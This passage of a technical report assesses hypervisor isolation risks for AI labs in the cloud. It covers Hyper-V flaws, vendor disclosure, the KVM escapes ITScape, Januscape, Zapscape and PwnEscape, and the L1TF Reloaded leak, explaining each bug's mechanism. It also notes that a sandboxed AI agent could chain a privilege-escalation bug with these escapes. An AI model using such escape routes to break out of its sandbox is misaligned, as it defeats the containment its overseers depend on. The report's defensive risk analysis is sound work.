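A third flaw from June, CVE-2026-47652, involves hypercalls, a guest's direct requests to the hypervisor. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-47652*, a guest could trigger it with a hypercall whose payload was too large or malformed. If so, the flaw is probably in the hypervisor itself, beneath the root partition. The exact mechanism is uncertain because Action1 calls it a buffer overflow, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-47652*, a security company's copy of Microsoft's data, calls it an out-of-bounds read.

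### Why the scores mislead too

A CVSS score comes from a vector, a short list of ratings. These include how the attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges they need, whether a victim has to do something, and how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another rating, scope, records whether the damage extends beyond what the flawed component's security authority covers. An attack that starts in a guest and ends on the host seems to be a clear change of scope.

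Microsoft doesn't always rate scope the same way. It gave CVE-2026-40402 and CVE-2026-45607 identical vectors except for scope, which it rated "changed" for the first and "unchanged" for the second. The first therefore scores 9.3 and the second 8.4, even though the first usually crashes the host and the second could let a guest run code there.

Both ratings are defensible. The scope changes if the scorer starts from the guest, where the attacker is, but not if the scorer starts from the faulty code, because both the code and the damage are on the host. Filtering the Hyper-V record for "scope changed" would therefore miss a flaw that Microsoft describes as leading from a guest to the host.

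CVE-2026-47652 has the same CVSS vector as CVE-2026-40402, except that the attacker needs high privileges, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2. If administrator rights inside a guest are enough, this requirement does not protect a lab, because every cloud customer has those rights in their own guest.

CVE-2026-50680 has the same CVSS vector as CVE-2026-47652. Microsoft says an attacker could gain SYSTEM privileges, which give full control of a Windows installation, but doesn't say whether the attacker starts in a guest. The changed scope makes a guest escape plausible but doesn't establish it.

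Scores can also change after publication. Microsoft's *Windows Hyper-V Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gave CVE-2026-45641 a score of 8.4, with no privileges required. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45641* (2026) later showed a score of 7.8 for the same faulty code, with low privileges required.

### Flaws that stay inside one system

CVE-2026-54129 has the same "elevation of privilege" label as the virtual switch flaw, but it is on the guest side, in netvsc.sys, the Windows driver that a guest uses to send network traffic to the host. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Hyper-V netvsc Out-Of-Bounds Read Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker who can already run low-privileged code in a Windows guest could take over that guest's kernel.

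This gives a hostile co-tenant nothing new, since they already control their own guest's kernel. It might matter to a lab that runs untrusted programs under a restricted account in one of its Windows guests, but the lab can install the update itself without waiting for Azure.

CVE-2026-21244 has the more alarming title, "remote code execution". STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21244* shows a local attack with no change of scope and a need for user interaction, which means someone other than the attacker has to take part, perhaps by opening a file. The unchanged scope is weak evidence on its own, given CVE-2026-45607. The need for user interaction is stronger evidence, because an attacker in a rented guest would normally have no way to get Azure's staff to open a file on the host.

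Microsoft rates CVE-2026-50485 as having no impact on confidentiality or integrity, so the flaw could interrupt a lab's work but not reveal its model weights. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the flaw would stop the host or only a guest.

The titles of the other 18 flaws aren't enough to classify them:

- **Elevation of privilege:** CVE-2025-53155, CVE-2025-54091, CVE-2025-54092, CVE-2025-54115, CVE-2025-55328, CVE-2026-25170, CVE-2026-54127 and CVE-2026-72961
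- **Remote code execution:** CVE-2025-48807, CVE-2025-55224, CVE-2026-69603 and CVE-2026-80083
- **Information disclosure:** CVE-2025-60706, CVE-2026-20825, CVE-2026-42972 and CVE-2026-61368
- **Denial of service:** CVE-2025-47999 and CVE-2025-62567

An "information disclosure" flaw, for instance, might leak host memory to a guest or only data between two users of one machine. Three of the 18 date from September 2026: CVE-2026-69603, CVE-2026-72961 and CVE-2026-80083. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) lists them with scores between 8.2 and 8.8 and reports that Microsoft considers exploitation unlikely.

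### The flaws that attackers exploited in January 2025

In January 2025 Microsoft fixed three Hyper-V flaws that attackers were already using. All three are in the NT Kernel Integration VSP, a host driver that handles communication with guests over VMBus. Even so, probably none of them let an attacker escape from a guest to the host.

The evidence is clearest for two of the three flaws, CVE-2025-21334 and CVE-2025-21335. *CVE-2025-21335*, by the pseudonymous researcher splintersfury, states that the flaw is not a guest-to-host escape and that the attacker must already be running code on the host. splintersfury's *CVE-2025-21334* says the same about the flaw it covers, but describes the third, CVE-2025-21333, as guest-to-host.

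Other sources describe CVE-2025-21333 differently. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-21333* (2025) shows a local attack with no change of scope. Stack.watch's *Windows Hyper-V NT Kernel Integration VSP Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces CISA's description of a local attacker who gains SYSTEM privileges. CISA's wording suggests that local privilege gain is more likely, although neither source explicitly rules out an attack from a guest.

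An attacker who had already taken over a guest's worker process could still use flaws like these to complete an escape, provided that process could reach the faulty driver.

### Did these flaws reach Azure's own hosts?

Microsoft's advisories don't provide this information about Azure's hosts. In its advisory for CVE-2026-40402, Microsoft lists versions of Windows Server 2022 and Windows 11, links to their updates, and says customers must act to resolve the problem. That instruction suits a company that runs Hyper-V on its own premises, but an Azure customer can't update the host, and the advisory doesn't mention Azure's hosts.

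Azure uses the same hypervisor as Windows Server, so a flaw in hypercall handling could well have been present on Azure's hosts too. The virtual switch flaw could also have been present, because a host needs the switch to offer ordinary Hyper-V networking. Action1 lists affected versions from Windows Server 2012 to Windows Server 2025, which suggests the faulty code was old and widely shared.

CVE-2026-40402 is harder to judge. It affected Windows Server 2022 and one release of Windows 11, but Microsoft's list doesn't include Windows Server 2025. Azure's hosts run their own edition of Windows, which may or may not have had the flaw. Microsoft could also have fixed Azure before it published any of these advisories.

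Microsoft publishes CVEs for some services that only it operates. In September 2026, for example, it gave a flaw in Azure AI Language a CVE and a score of 10.0. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) credits the company for listing flaws in its cloud systems at all. Microsoft could do the same for Azure's hosts, but its Hyper-V advisories don't specify whether those hosts are affected.

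### What Google publishes

Google is more direct about its hosts. Google Cloud issued a bulletin for each of the two KVM escapes when they became public in July and August 2026. In both bulletins, Google confirmed that the flaw affected its hosts, described live patching as the remedy, and told Compute Engine customers that they didn't need to do anything. Google also reported that it had seen no exploitation.

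According to the July bulletin, any x86 guest on an Intel server that supported nested virtualization was potentially exposed, even if the guest didn't use the feature.

Both flaws were in Linux code that anyone can read, so they would have become public whatever Google did. None of Google's 42 bulletins from February 20 to August 7, 2026 is about its private virtual machine monitor or its Titanium cards. Those components may have had no serious flaws, or Google may have found and fixed some without publishing a bulletin.

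Google has assigned CVEs to some flaws in its other private services but not to others, so a flaw in its hosts might or might not get one. It assigned a CVE to an App Engine flaw that leaked request logs between customers, but not to a Cloud Logging flaw that could have sent sensitive logs to an outsider.

One of those 42 bulletins describes a way to steal AI models without exploiting a hypervisor. Vertex AI Experiments, part of Google's machine-learning service, used predictable names for storage buckets. An attacker could create a bucket with the expected name first, then steal or poison another customer's model. Google issued a CVE for this flaw as well. Hypervisor flaws are therefore only some of the ways a lab could lose a model in the cloud.

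### What AWS publishes

AWS could issue a CVE for a Nitro escape, because Amazon assigns its own CVEs. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, counted 139 records from Amazon over 180 days. One is for the engine of Neptune, a database service that AWS manages for customers, so Amazon doesn't limit CVEs to software that people install on their own machines.

No known record describes an escape from the Nitro Hypervisor. This is some evidence that no outside researcher has publicly demonstrated one, but much weaker evidence that no flaw allowing an escape has existed, because AWS could have found and fixed one privately.

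AWS's bulletins are most detailed when customers have something to install. In its Firecracker bulletins, AWS lists affected versions and tells users to upgrade. It handles KVM flaws similarly. AWS's *CVE-2026-72286* (2026) covers a flaw in KVM's support for AMD's encrypted guests and gives its status for each kernel package in Amazon Linux, the operating system AWS offers to customers. This helps someone who runs KVM on Amazon Linux, but it doesn't show whether the Nitro Hypervisor contained the same code.

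AWS may also report on its own services when a flaw affects Linux broadly. In May 2026, after several Linux flaws that let ordinary users gain administrator rights were disclosed, AWS (2026) published patching timelines for the affected services.

AWS tends to give a conclusion about attacks on EC2's hosts. *L1TF Reloaded* is an attack that leaks memory through the processor. thenote.app's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* reproduces a post in which AWS states that guest data on Nitro is not at risk and that customers need take no additional action. As with Firecracker's PCI flaw, readers can't tell from that conclusion alone whether a lab ever depended on AWS to patch quickly.

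### Why counting CVEs can't rank the designs

The number of CVEs for a product is roughly the number of flaws in it, multiplied by the share that people find and the share of those that the vendor publishes. Two hypervisors with the same number of flaws can therefore have very different CVE counts. Suppose each has 100 flaws. If researchers find 30% of the flaws in one and its vendor publishes them all, it has 30 CVEs. If they find 10% of the flaws in the other and its vendor publishes one in ten of those, it has one.

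Microsoft has to publish Hyper-V flaws because it sells Hyper-V as part of Windows, and the people who run it need to know which update to install. MORSE, one of Microsoft's own security teams, found CVE-2026-45607 and CVE-2026-47652, and both became public. Nobody outside AWS installs the Nitro Hypervisor, so if AWS's engineers found similar flaws in it, they could fix them across the fleet without needing to tell anyone else.

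Access to a hypervisor's code affects how many flaws people find in it. Hyper-V is harder to examine than KVM, whose source code is public, and easier to examine than Nitro and Google's monitor, whose code is private. Microsoft keeps the source code private, but anyone with a copy of Windows can disassemble Hyper-V's compiled programs or compare them before and after an update.

Payments also draw researchers to some targets over others. Google's kvmCTF pays for attacks on the kernel part of KVM but not for attacks on a virtual machine monitor. Zero Day Initiative buys reports on many commercial products, and eight of Microsoft's July 2026 CVEs came through it.

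Because Hyper-V is widely deployed, its vulnerability total includes flaws that may have nothing to do with a cloud. CVE-2026-50485 affected 27 Windows releases and editions, including some for desktop computers and some as old as Windows Server 2012. The total includes flaws in features that Azure may not use and flaws in the guest, such as CVE-2026-54129.

The amount of searching for vulnerabilities can also change quickly. Zero Day Initiative counted 621 new Microsoft CVEs in July 2026, when the year's total had already passed that of any other year in the past 20. Cisco Talos counted 973 in September. Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* attributes July's jump to a "deluge" from AI, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft fixes 974 vulnerabilities in record-breaking September Patch Tuesday* (2026) also credits AI-assisted discovery. Microsoft's code is unlikely to have become so much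 worse in a few months. The totals also vary by source, with Sophos counting 575 for July.

### Comparisons that hold up

Advisories give a reliable lower limit on the number of flaws in a hypervisor. Microsoft has confirmed that a guest could reach the host through Hyper-V, and Google has confirmed the same for KVM on its own servers, so neither boundary is unbreakable.

The advisories also help locate risk within a single product. Hyper-V has had guest-to-host flaws in the virtual switch and, if Action1 is right, in the code that handles hypercalls. Azure could protect its hosts from the switch flaw by sending all guest traffic through Azure Boost and closing the older software path. This wouldn't help with a flaw in hypercall handling, because every guest could still make hypercalls.

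Comparing what a single flaw gives an attacker is also valid, because the difference comes from where each design runs its device code and doesn't depend on how many flaws anyone has published. The virtual switch flaw alone might be enough for an attacker to reach a co-tenant's memory on Hyper-V, but an attacker who exploited Firecracker's PCI flaw would normally have needed a second bug.

The fairest way to compare providers is to look at how the same flaw affected each one's hosts. AWS and Google both built on KVM, so after a serious KVM bug, a lab could ask either provider whether its hosts ran the faulty code, whether a guest could reach it, and when the last host received the fix. The lab would learn more about its dependence on its provider from the answers than from any total of CVEs.

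## Demonstrated escapes from KVM

A working escape shows that a flaw can be exploited, at least on the machine where a researcher ran it, while an advisory describes only what the flaw might allow. Between 2021 and August 2026, researchers published four escapes that attack KVM inside the host's kernel. A fifth, published in October 2026, goes through the Linux networking code that runs beside KVM. None of the five needs a bug in QEMU, so replacing QEMU did not protect a provider from any of them.

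### VENOM and attacks on QEMU

Attackers trying to escape from KVM used to target QEMU. The best-known bug of that kind is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), which Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015. QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller stored a guest's commands in a fixed-size buffer. After certain commands, it failed to return to the start, so a guest could keep sending data until the controller wrote past the end of the buffer into QEMU's other memory.

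VENOM's faulty code, in QEMU's floppy controller, dated from 2004. Probably few cloud customers needed a floppy drive, but removing it from a guest's configuration didn't always eliminate the vulnerability, because a separate QEMU bug left the controller running. VENOM by itself gave an attacker control of only the monitor process, which a well-configured host confines. Providers could avoid the bug by using a monitor with no floppy controller, as Google did.

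### Wilhelm's 2021 escape

Wilhelm attacked KVM rather than QEMU because one KVM exploit might work on several clouds. An exploit for standard QEMU may be useless against the big providers, but they are unlikely to have changed KVM heavily, because it is small and they tend to contribute their changes to the public version.

The flaw he found, CVE-2021-29657, was a timing error. On AMD processors, KVM checked the outer guest's control block while it was still in the guest's memory and copied it afterwards. A guest with two processor cores could change a setting between the check and the copy, so KVM would use a value it had not checked.

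The relevant setting makes the processor stop an inner guest when it tries to start another guest. AMD's hardware doesn't support turning this setting off. When a guest got the "off" value past the check, KVM ran its code for starting a guest in a situation the code wasn't written for and overwrote its saved record of the outer guest. The processor could then keep using a list of permissions in memory that KVM had already freed. Once the host reused that memory, the guest could gain access to the host's processor registers.

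This is a use-after-free bug, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using whatever is there. ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, the KVM escapes of 2026, are also use-after-free bugs. In each, KVM fails to keep track of what is still using one of its own records.

Wilhelm built a complete escape, but few real hosts were in danger. The attack worked only on AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on. The flaw became exploitable only after a change to KVM in October 2020, and Linux's developers fixed it at the end of March 2021. Wilhelm expected that most production hosts had never run an affected kernel.

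### ITScape: an interrupt counted out twice

Hyunwoo Kim published all three of the 2026 KVM escapes that summer. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026), a notice sent to a security mailing list on June 11, described an escape from KVM on Arm processors (CVE-2026-46316), the first publicly known at the time.

The bug is in KVM's emulation of the Interrupt Translation Service, a part of Arm's interrupt controller. When a device sends a message to request attention, this service identifies the interrupt and the processor that should receive it. KVM caches recent results. It also counts how many parts of the kernel are using each interrupt's record and frees the record when the count reaches zero.

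KVM counts the cache as one user of each record it holds. If several of the guest's virtual processors made KVM clear the cache at the same moment, KVM could subtract that use twice. The count would then be too low, and KVM could free a record that another part of the emulator still needed.

The attacker needs control of the guest's kernel, which cloud customers normally have. Kim doesn't list nested virtualization as a requirement, so turning it off would not have protected a host. The bug was in Linux from April 25, 2024 to June 5, 2026.

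Kim's longer document, also titled *ITScape*, describes a test of the exploit on a simulated Arm server. The exploit created a file on the host owned by the root account, which proves that Kim's code ran with full administrator rights. However, the published test program ran on the host as an ordinary user and created the guest itself. A real attacker would have to do that preparation from inside a rented guest. Kim expects this to be easy for anyone who knows the target's virtualization software, and reports having an unreleased version that works in practice. The public evidence therefore shows the damage ITScape can do more clearly than it shows how easily a cloud customer could cause it.

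ITScape is also relevant to AWS's machine-checked proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs on Arm servers. The proof doesn't yet cover the engine's virtual interrupt controller, and ITScape shows that a flaw in this kind of component can give a guest control of the whole machine. The engine's code is different from KVM's, though, and Rust's normal memory management would prevent many use-after-free errors.

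### Januscape: the right address in the wrong role

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which Kim published in early July, is a vulnerability in the shadow-paging code that KVM uses for nested guests. Shadow pages are the tables that translate an inner guest's addresses. KVM creates them in more than one situation, and their entries follow different rules in each.

When the outer guest has written a page table, KVM makes a shadow page to match it, and entry 5 of the shadow page points wherever entry 5 of the guest's table points. When the guest has instead mapped a large block of memory with a single entry, KVM has to divide the block into small pages itself, and entry 5 of the shadow page always points five pages past the start of the block. KVM labels each shadow page with a "role", which records which of these cases applies, along with details such as permissions.

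As a simplified example, suppose a guest stores a page table in its memory page 1,000, and entry 5 of that table leads to page 7,300. KVM has one shadow page for this table and another for a large block that starts at page 1,000. In the second shadow page, entry 5 leads to page 1,005. Both shadow pages have the address 1,000, but they have different roles.

When KVM needed a shadow page and found one already in position, it reused that page if the address matched, without checking the role. It could therefore use the shadow page created for the block as if it matched the guest's table.

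For every guest page, KVM keeps a list of the shadow entries that lead to it, so that it can remove them when the page is no longer available. It puts entry 5 on the list for page 7,300, which is where the entry leads. But the shadow page still has the role of a divided block, so when KVM later removes the entry, it adds 5 to 1,000, checks page 1,005's list and finds nothing. The listing under page 7,300 remains and refers to a shadow page that KVM is about to free.

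In the milder case, KVM detects that its records disagree and halts the host. In the worse case, it later follows the stale listing and changes memory that the kernel has since reassigned. The fix makes KVM compare the role as well as the address before it reuses a page.

UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* dates the mistake to Linux 2.6.36, released in 2010. The university knew of no attacks when it issued the announcement. Google's engineers had been reviewing and fuzzing KVM since at least 2014, but the bug remained for more than another decade. Fast patching therefore gives a lab only limited protection. A provider that patched every host within an hour of Kim's notice would still have run the faulty code for as long as it had offered nested virtualization.

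Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* calls Januscape the first guest-to-host exploit that works on both Intel and AMD processors. It uses a bug in KVM's shadow-paging code, which runs on both, whereas Wilhelm's bug was in code for AMD's virtualization instructions. The attacker needs control of the guest's kernel, and the host must expose nested virtualization. Kim released only code that crashes the host.

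### Zapscape: freeing a page still in use

Kim found Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) in the same shadow-paging code, but it has a different cause, so a host with the Januscape fix was still vulnerable. Shadow pages form a tree. The processor starts at a page called the root and follows entries down to the target page. KVM counts how many processor registers are using a page as a root, and it must not free the page until the count is zero.

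KVM limits how many shadow pages a guest can have. When a guest exceeds the limit, KVM "zaps" some of them by removing a page and then working down through the pages below it. This downward pass did not check the root count, so if the same shadow page was a lower page in one tree and the root of another, KVM could free it while a virtual processor was still using it.

The faulty code was in Linux from July 8, 2020 to July 21, 2026. An attacker again needs control of the guest's kernel, and The Hacker News (2026) confirms that the risk applies when a host exposes nested virtualization to untrusted guests. Intel hosts are vulnerable only if they offer the outer guest both four-level and five-level second-stage page tables. This condition does not apply to AMD hosts.

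Kim published more for Zapscape than for Januscape. The demonstration program runs as an ordinary user on a host with Linux 7.1.3, creates a guest that triggers the bug, and leaves a root-owned file on the host. The bug is in KVM, and the demonstration uses QEMU only to simulate the physical AMD server that runs the attacked host kernel. To use the exploit on a real cloud, an attacker would have to adapt it to the provider's kernel and move part of it into the guest's kernel, which Kim considers "not a difficult task".

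Having to control the guest's kernel does not hinder a hostile cloud customer, but it may hinder an AI agent running under a restricted account inside a sandbox. The agent would first need to exploit another bug to become administrator of its own guest. Kim gives the Linux flaw Dirty Frag as an example.

Januscape and Zapscape also threaten machines that aren't rented out to customers. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and some similar systems, any user account can open KVM's device file and create guests, so an ordinary user could exploit either bug to gain full administrator rights. Kim found that Zapscape is easier and more reliable to exploit this way. A lab that lets staff or agents run programs on its own Linux servers would have to patch those servers itself.

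Two related KVM flaws from 2026, CVE-2026-46317 and CVE-2026-46113, have their own identifiers. Kim recommends patching CVE-2026-46317 together with ITScape, although Kim's working exploit uses only CVE-2026-46316. Operators have to check for each flaw separately, because a fix for one KVM flaw may leave a neighboring flaw in place, as the Januscape fix did.

### What a win in kvmCTF proves

The public Januscape code only crashes a host, but Kim reports using the bug successfully in kvmCTF, Google's bounty program for KVM, before anyone had patched it. That is good evidence that the bug can do more than crash a host.

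The program works like a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. Participants log in to a guest in a lab provided by Google and try their exploits against the host. If they succeed, they get a flag, a secret value that serves as proof. Ars Technica reported in July 2026 that Google paid $250,000 for a Linux vulnerability that allows guest VM escapes. That is the reward for a full escape, while a crash alone would have earned $20,000.

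The winning exploit has not been published, so outsiders can't measure how reliable it is. But the flag is better evidence than Kim's own tests of ITScape and Zapscape, because Google ran the host and decided what counted as success.

A win in kvmCTF proves that a guest can take over a host through KVM's public code, but not that the same program would work unchanged on Compute Engine. An exploit often depends on the exact version and settings of the host's kernel, which providers customize and don't publish. Google had also removed some of KVM's device emulation from its production hosts years earlier. For Januscape, Google partly answered whether the attack applied to production when it confirmed that its cloud hosts had the flaw.

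Failed attempts also matter less on a test host. Wilhelm's exploit and ITScape depend on two processors acting at nearly the same moment, so an attacker may have to try many times. A participant who crashes the test host loses some time. An attacker who crashes a production host stops every guest on it, including the one they wanted to steal from, and gives the provider a crash report to investigate. The attacker's next guest may then start on a different server. This makes stealing a particular lab's model weights harder than winning a flag, although it gives little protection against an exploit that works the first time.

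### PwnEscape: through the host's network code

In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered a total of $1 million to researchers who could break out of Vercel Sandbox, which runs each customer's untrusted code in a Firecracker guest. Within three days of starting on the challenge, researchers at the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw behind PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), using an OpenAI model to help analyze the source code.

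Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, the finders' own account from October 15, explains that the flaw found through Vercel's sandbox bounty is in the host's Linux networking software. The attack crosses the boundary that KVM is supposed to enforce, but it doesn't use a bug in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, calling the discovery a "KVM 0day". Wallen's article made the same mistake of placing the flaw in KVM.

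The flaw concerns checksums, which a sender calculates from a packet's contents and the receiver recalculates to detect damage. Linux often postpones the calculation, and the packet travels through the kernel with two numbers that give the positions where the calculation should start and where the kernel should write the result. When a guest's network adapter is a virtio device, the guest supplies these numbers and the host may perform the write.

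The host's kernel checked the packet's IPv4 header, which holds the addresses and lengths that determine how the kernel handles the packet, and completed the checksum later. By choosing suitable numbers, a guest could make the kernel write the checksum into the header it had already checked. Yibelo traces the mistake to a change of reference point. A packet arrives with local network headers in front of the IPv4 header, and the kernel later strips them off or skips past them. A position that looked acceptable when measured from the start of the whole packet could be inside the IPv4 header.

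Wilhelm's bug also let the guest influence data after the kernel had checked it but before the kernel used it. The two bugs are in unrelated parts of Linux, so an operator who searched only KVM for such mistakes would have missed the one outside it.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what the researchers did on Vercel's live service from what they did on their own machines:

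| Result | Where the researchers showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading about 32 bytes of host memory per packet | Vercel's production sandboxes, as Vercel confirmed |
| Crashing the host with two packets | The researchers' own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Running code on the host as administrator | The researchers' own machines |

PwnEscape is therefore the only one of the five escapes publicly demonstrated on a commercial service, though the demonstration covered only the memory leak. According to Vercel, none of the submissions it received demonstrated access to customers' secrets, files or application data.

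A guest could repeat the leak for as long as it could send packets. At 100,000 packets per second, it would collect a terabyte in about three and a half days if every packet returned new data. An attacker who couldn't choose the addresses might keep receiving data from the same few areas of memory. A key or password in one of those areas would then be a greater worry than the model weights.

Yibelo took the attack further in November, reporting in *Firecracker VM Escape* that it ran code as root on the host of a Firecracker test setup while the guest kept running normally. Firecracker's short device list and Rust code didn't prevent this, because the attack reached the host's memory through the kernel flaw. No one had publicly demonstrated full code execution on a host using Firecracker's own two 2026 bugs.

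The attacker must already be running code in a guest. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) describes the vulnerable hosts as those whose KVM guests connect through virtio's network device. None of these accounts lists nested virtualization as a requirement. The flaw has a score of 9.3 in its CVE record. By mid-October there was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the Linux fix, which refuses to complete a checksum if its position falls inside the IPv4 header. It applies this check in five places. Tsirkin describes the change as defense in depth and points to a fuller check that belongs where packets enter the kernel. Installing the fix therefore blocks the known attack, but operators may need a later update to remove the underlying weakness.

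Vercel's sandboxes run on bare-metal servers rented from AWS. These servers don't run the Nitro Hypervisor, so the leak is not evidence of a flaw in AWS's own isolation, and Vercel, not AWS, had to fix the hosts' Linux kernels.

### Which precautions would have worked

Replacing QEMU and turning off nested virtualization each remove part of a host's attack surface. Their effects on the known escapes hardly overlap.

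| Escape | Faulty host code | Effect of replacing QEMU | Effect of turning off nested virtualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | QEMU's floppy controller | Prevents it | None |
| CVE-2021-29657 | KVM's nested virtualization on AMD | None | Prevents it |
| ITScape | KVM's Arm interrupt controller | None | None |
| Januscape | KVM's shadow paging | None | Prevents it |
| Zapscape | KVM's shadow paging | None | Prevents it |
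| PwnEscape | Linux networking | None if packets still pass through the same host code | None |

Providers that replaced QEMU avoided VENOM, and they avoid the QEMU flaws that researchers continue to find, including one that an AI system turned into an escape. But replacing QEMU doesn't fix flaws in the host kernel, and the KVM exploits of 2026 compromised that kernel directly, without the attacker having to break out of a monitor first.

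Disabling nested virtualization blocked Januscape's guest-to-host escape without a new kernel. Operators who had never enabled the feature were protected from that escape even before anyone knew about the bug. The setting has to apply to the whole host, not just to the lab's own guest.

Disabling nested virtualization in KVM itself is safer than only hiding it from guests. An attacker who had taken over a monitor through another bug might be able to use KVM's device file to create a new guest with nested virtualization on, then exploit Januscape from there. A strict system-call filter could block this.

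Many customers want nested virtualization, however. Wilhelm noted in 2021 that Microsoft was promoting Windows security features that depend on virtualization, so a cloud needs nested virtualization to run Windows with those features enabled. Companies that run Firecracker inside rented virtual machines need it too. AWS extended it to ordinary instances five months before Kim published Januscape.

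Other changes would help against ITScape and PwnEscape. Google's engineers planned to move interrupt controllers out of the kernel on x86 servers, and the same approach would have reduced the damage from a bug like ITScape. To guard against PwnEscape, a host can give each guest a direct connection to a network card, so the guest's packets bypass the host's Linux networking code. The card's firmware then has to handle whatever the guest sends.

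## Memory leaks between virtual machines through the processor

A guest can read memory it shouldn't through the processor even when the hypervisor's code works as intended, whereas each of the KVM and Linux escapes began with a mistake in the host's code. In 2025, researchers used a processor leak to steal a private key from another guest on Google Cloud. On AWS, the same attack read some of the host's memory but no guest's data.

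### How correct code can leak

Suppose a hypervisor keeps a table of 100 entries, and a guest requests entry 5,000. The hypervisor's code compares that number with the table's length and refuses the request. But fetching the length from memory takes time, so the processor predicts the result of the comparison and continues. If the last thousand requests were valid, it predicts that this one is too, and reads whatever is in memory where entry 5,000 would be. This is called speculative execution. When the length arrives, the processor discards the result, so the program never receives it.

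By then the data is in the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor, and the processor doesn't remove it. A program can't inspect the cache directly, but cached data loads faster, so an attacker can work out what is there by timing memory reads.

Reviewing the hypervisor's source code won't reveal memory leaks through the processor. AWS's proof of its isolation engine doesn't rule them out either, because it assumes that the hardware is correct, according to Saidi.

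### L1TF Reloaded

*Rain* combined two weaknesses that the industry had known about since January 2018 into an attack called L1TF Reloaded. The paper is by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham.

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is a flaw in Intel's server processors up to the Skylake generation. Each core has its own small cache, called L1. A processor should stop a memory access when it reaches a page table entry that the guest has marked invalid. An affected processor first looks in the L1 cache for data at the physical address in that entry, skipping the second-stage tables that normally confine the guest. A guest can write any address into its own page table, so it can read any of the server's memory that is in its core's L1 cache.

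The other weakness, a "half-Spectre gadget", is a table lookup like the one in the example above. A full Spectre attack also needs a second memory read to reveal the value the processor fetched by mistake. Developers look for and remove such pairs, but they mostly ignored single lookups, which are extremely common and seemed harmless.

Providers had protected older servers from L1TF by clearing the L1 cache before a guest resumed, at least when they thought the cache might hold sensitive data. They also used core scheduling, which stops different customers' guests from running on one core at the same time. But a core usually runs two hardware threads, and one can be running the hypervisor while the other is still running a guest. Pausing the second thread whenever the first switched to the hypervisor would close this gap but slow the server down. Linux's developers doubted that anyone could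 exploit such a brief overlap.

The attack used that moment:

1. The attacker rents a guest with two virtual processors. Core scheduling puts both on the same physical core, which is what the attack needs.
2. One virtual processor repeatedly makes a hypercall that asks KVM to look up a table entry. After enough valid requests, it sends a number far outside the table.
3. The processor guesses that the number is valid and loads the host memory at that position into the L1 cache. KVM's check then fails, and KVM returns normally.
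4. The other virtual processor uses L1TF to read the data before it leaves the cache.

This lets the attacker read memory but doesn't show where anything is stored. The researchers' program started from KVM's records of its own guest and followed one memory address to the next. It found the host's page tables, then the list of programs running on the host, then the victim's page tables, and finally a web server inside the victim's guest. Because the leak was unreliable, the program repeatedly checked that it had reached the right data. The private key was built from two prime numbers, so the program could also detect a misread key by testing whether the numbers were prime.

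### The tests on Google Cloud and AWS

The researchers rented whole servers from Google and AWS and attacked only their own guests. Both providers agreed to the tests and confirmed that these servers used the same hardware and software as shared ones. Neither provider told the team which kernel or defenses it was running.

| Result | Google Cloud (N1 server) | AWS (C5 server) |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate used in the attack | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second |
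| Bytes read correctly at that rate | About 50% | About 95% |
| Reading host memory | Yes | Yes, but not all of it |
| Discovering other guests on the server | Yes | Yes |
| Reading another guest's memory | Yes, including the web server's private key | No |

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the entire key, and successful runs took an average of 14.2 hours. Finding KVM's table in memory took most of that time and could take from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took about 24 minutes. In a further test with added guests that generated heavy memory, disk and network traffic, all ten runs succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours.

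Google had an unpublished defense that made the leak less accurate, but the attack still worked. The researchers experimented for several months, and neither company's monitoring detected them, although Google had been watching for certain L1TF attacks since 2018.

At one byte per second, copying a terabyte of model weights would take more than 30,000 years, so the realistic target is a password or key.

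AWS removed a great deal of software from its hosts, but Nitro's design documents don't list the parts of KVM that it kept. The experiment's attack worked through the same KVM lookup on AWS, so the hypervisor on that C5 server still contained that code in 2025.

### What the providers did

The researchers reported the attack to both companies in May 2025 and made it public in August. They wrote a small change to KVM that keeps the processor from using an out-of-range number in that lookup, even speculatively. Linux developers adopted the change, and Google and AWS installed it.

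The change fixes one lookup. In 2020 Google tried to remove every such lookup it could find in KVM, but the team found this one after a few hours of reading the code. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) argues that searching for these lookups can't be a lasting solution, because no tool finds them all and developers keep adding more.

Google therefore also deployed address space isolation on its affected servers. KVM now normally runs with page tables that leave out sensitive data. It switches to the full page tables only when it needs that data, and the host can limit its slower protections to those times. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest award its cloud bounty program had made.

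AWS told customers on the AWS Security Blog that they didn't need to act, but repeated its advice to separate workloads into different instances, enclaves or functions. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that AWS had sponsored some of the team's work and credited Nitro's design, rather than a patch, with protecting guests.

The experiment supports AWS's explanation, within the limits of what it tested. The researchers read AWS's host memory, including the hypervisor's record describing another guest, but not that guest's own data. They concluded that the attack weakened AWS's security without putting customer data directly at risk. An attacker who knows where things are in host memory can exploit an ordinary bug more easily, because many defenses depend on hiding those locations.

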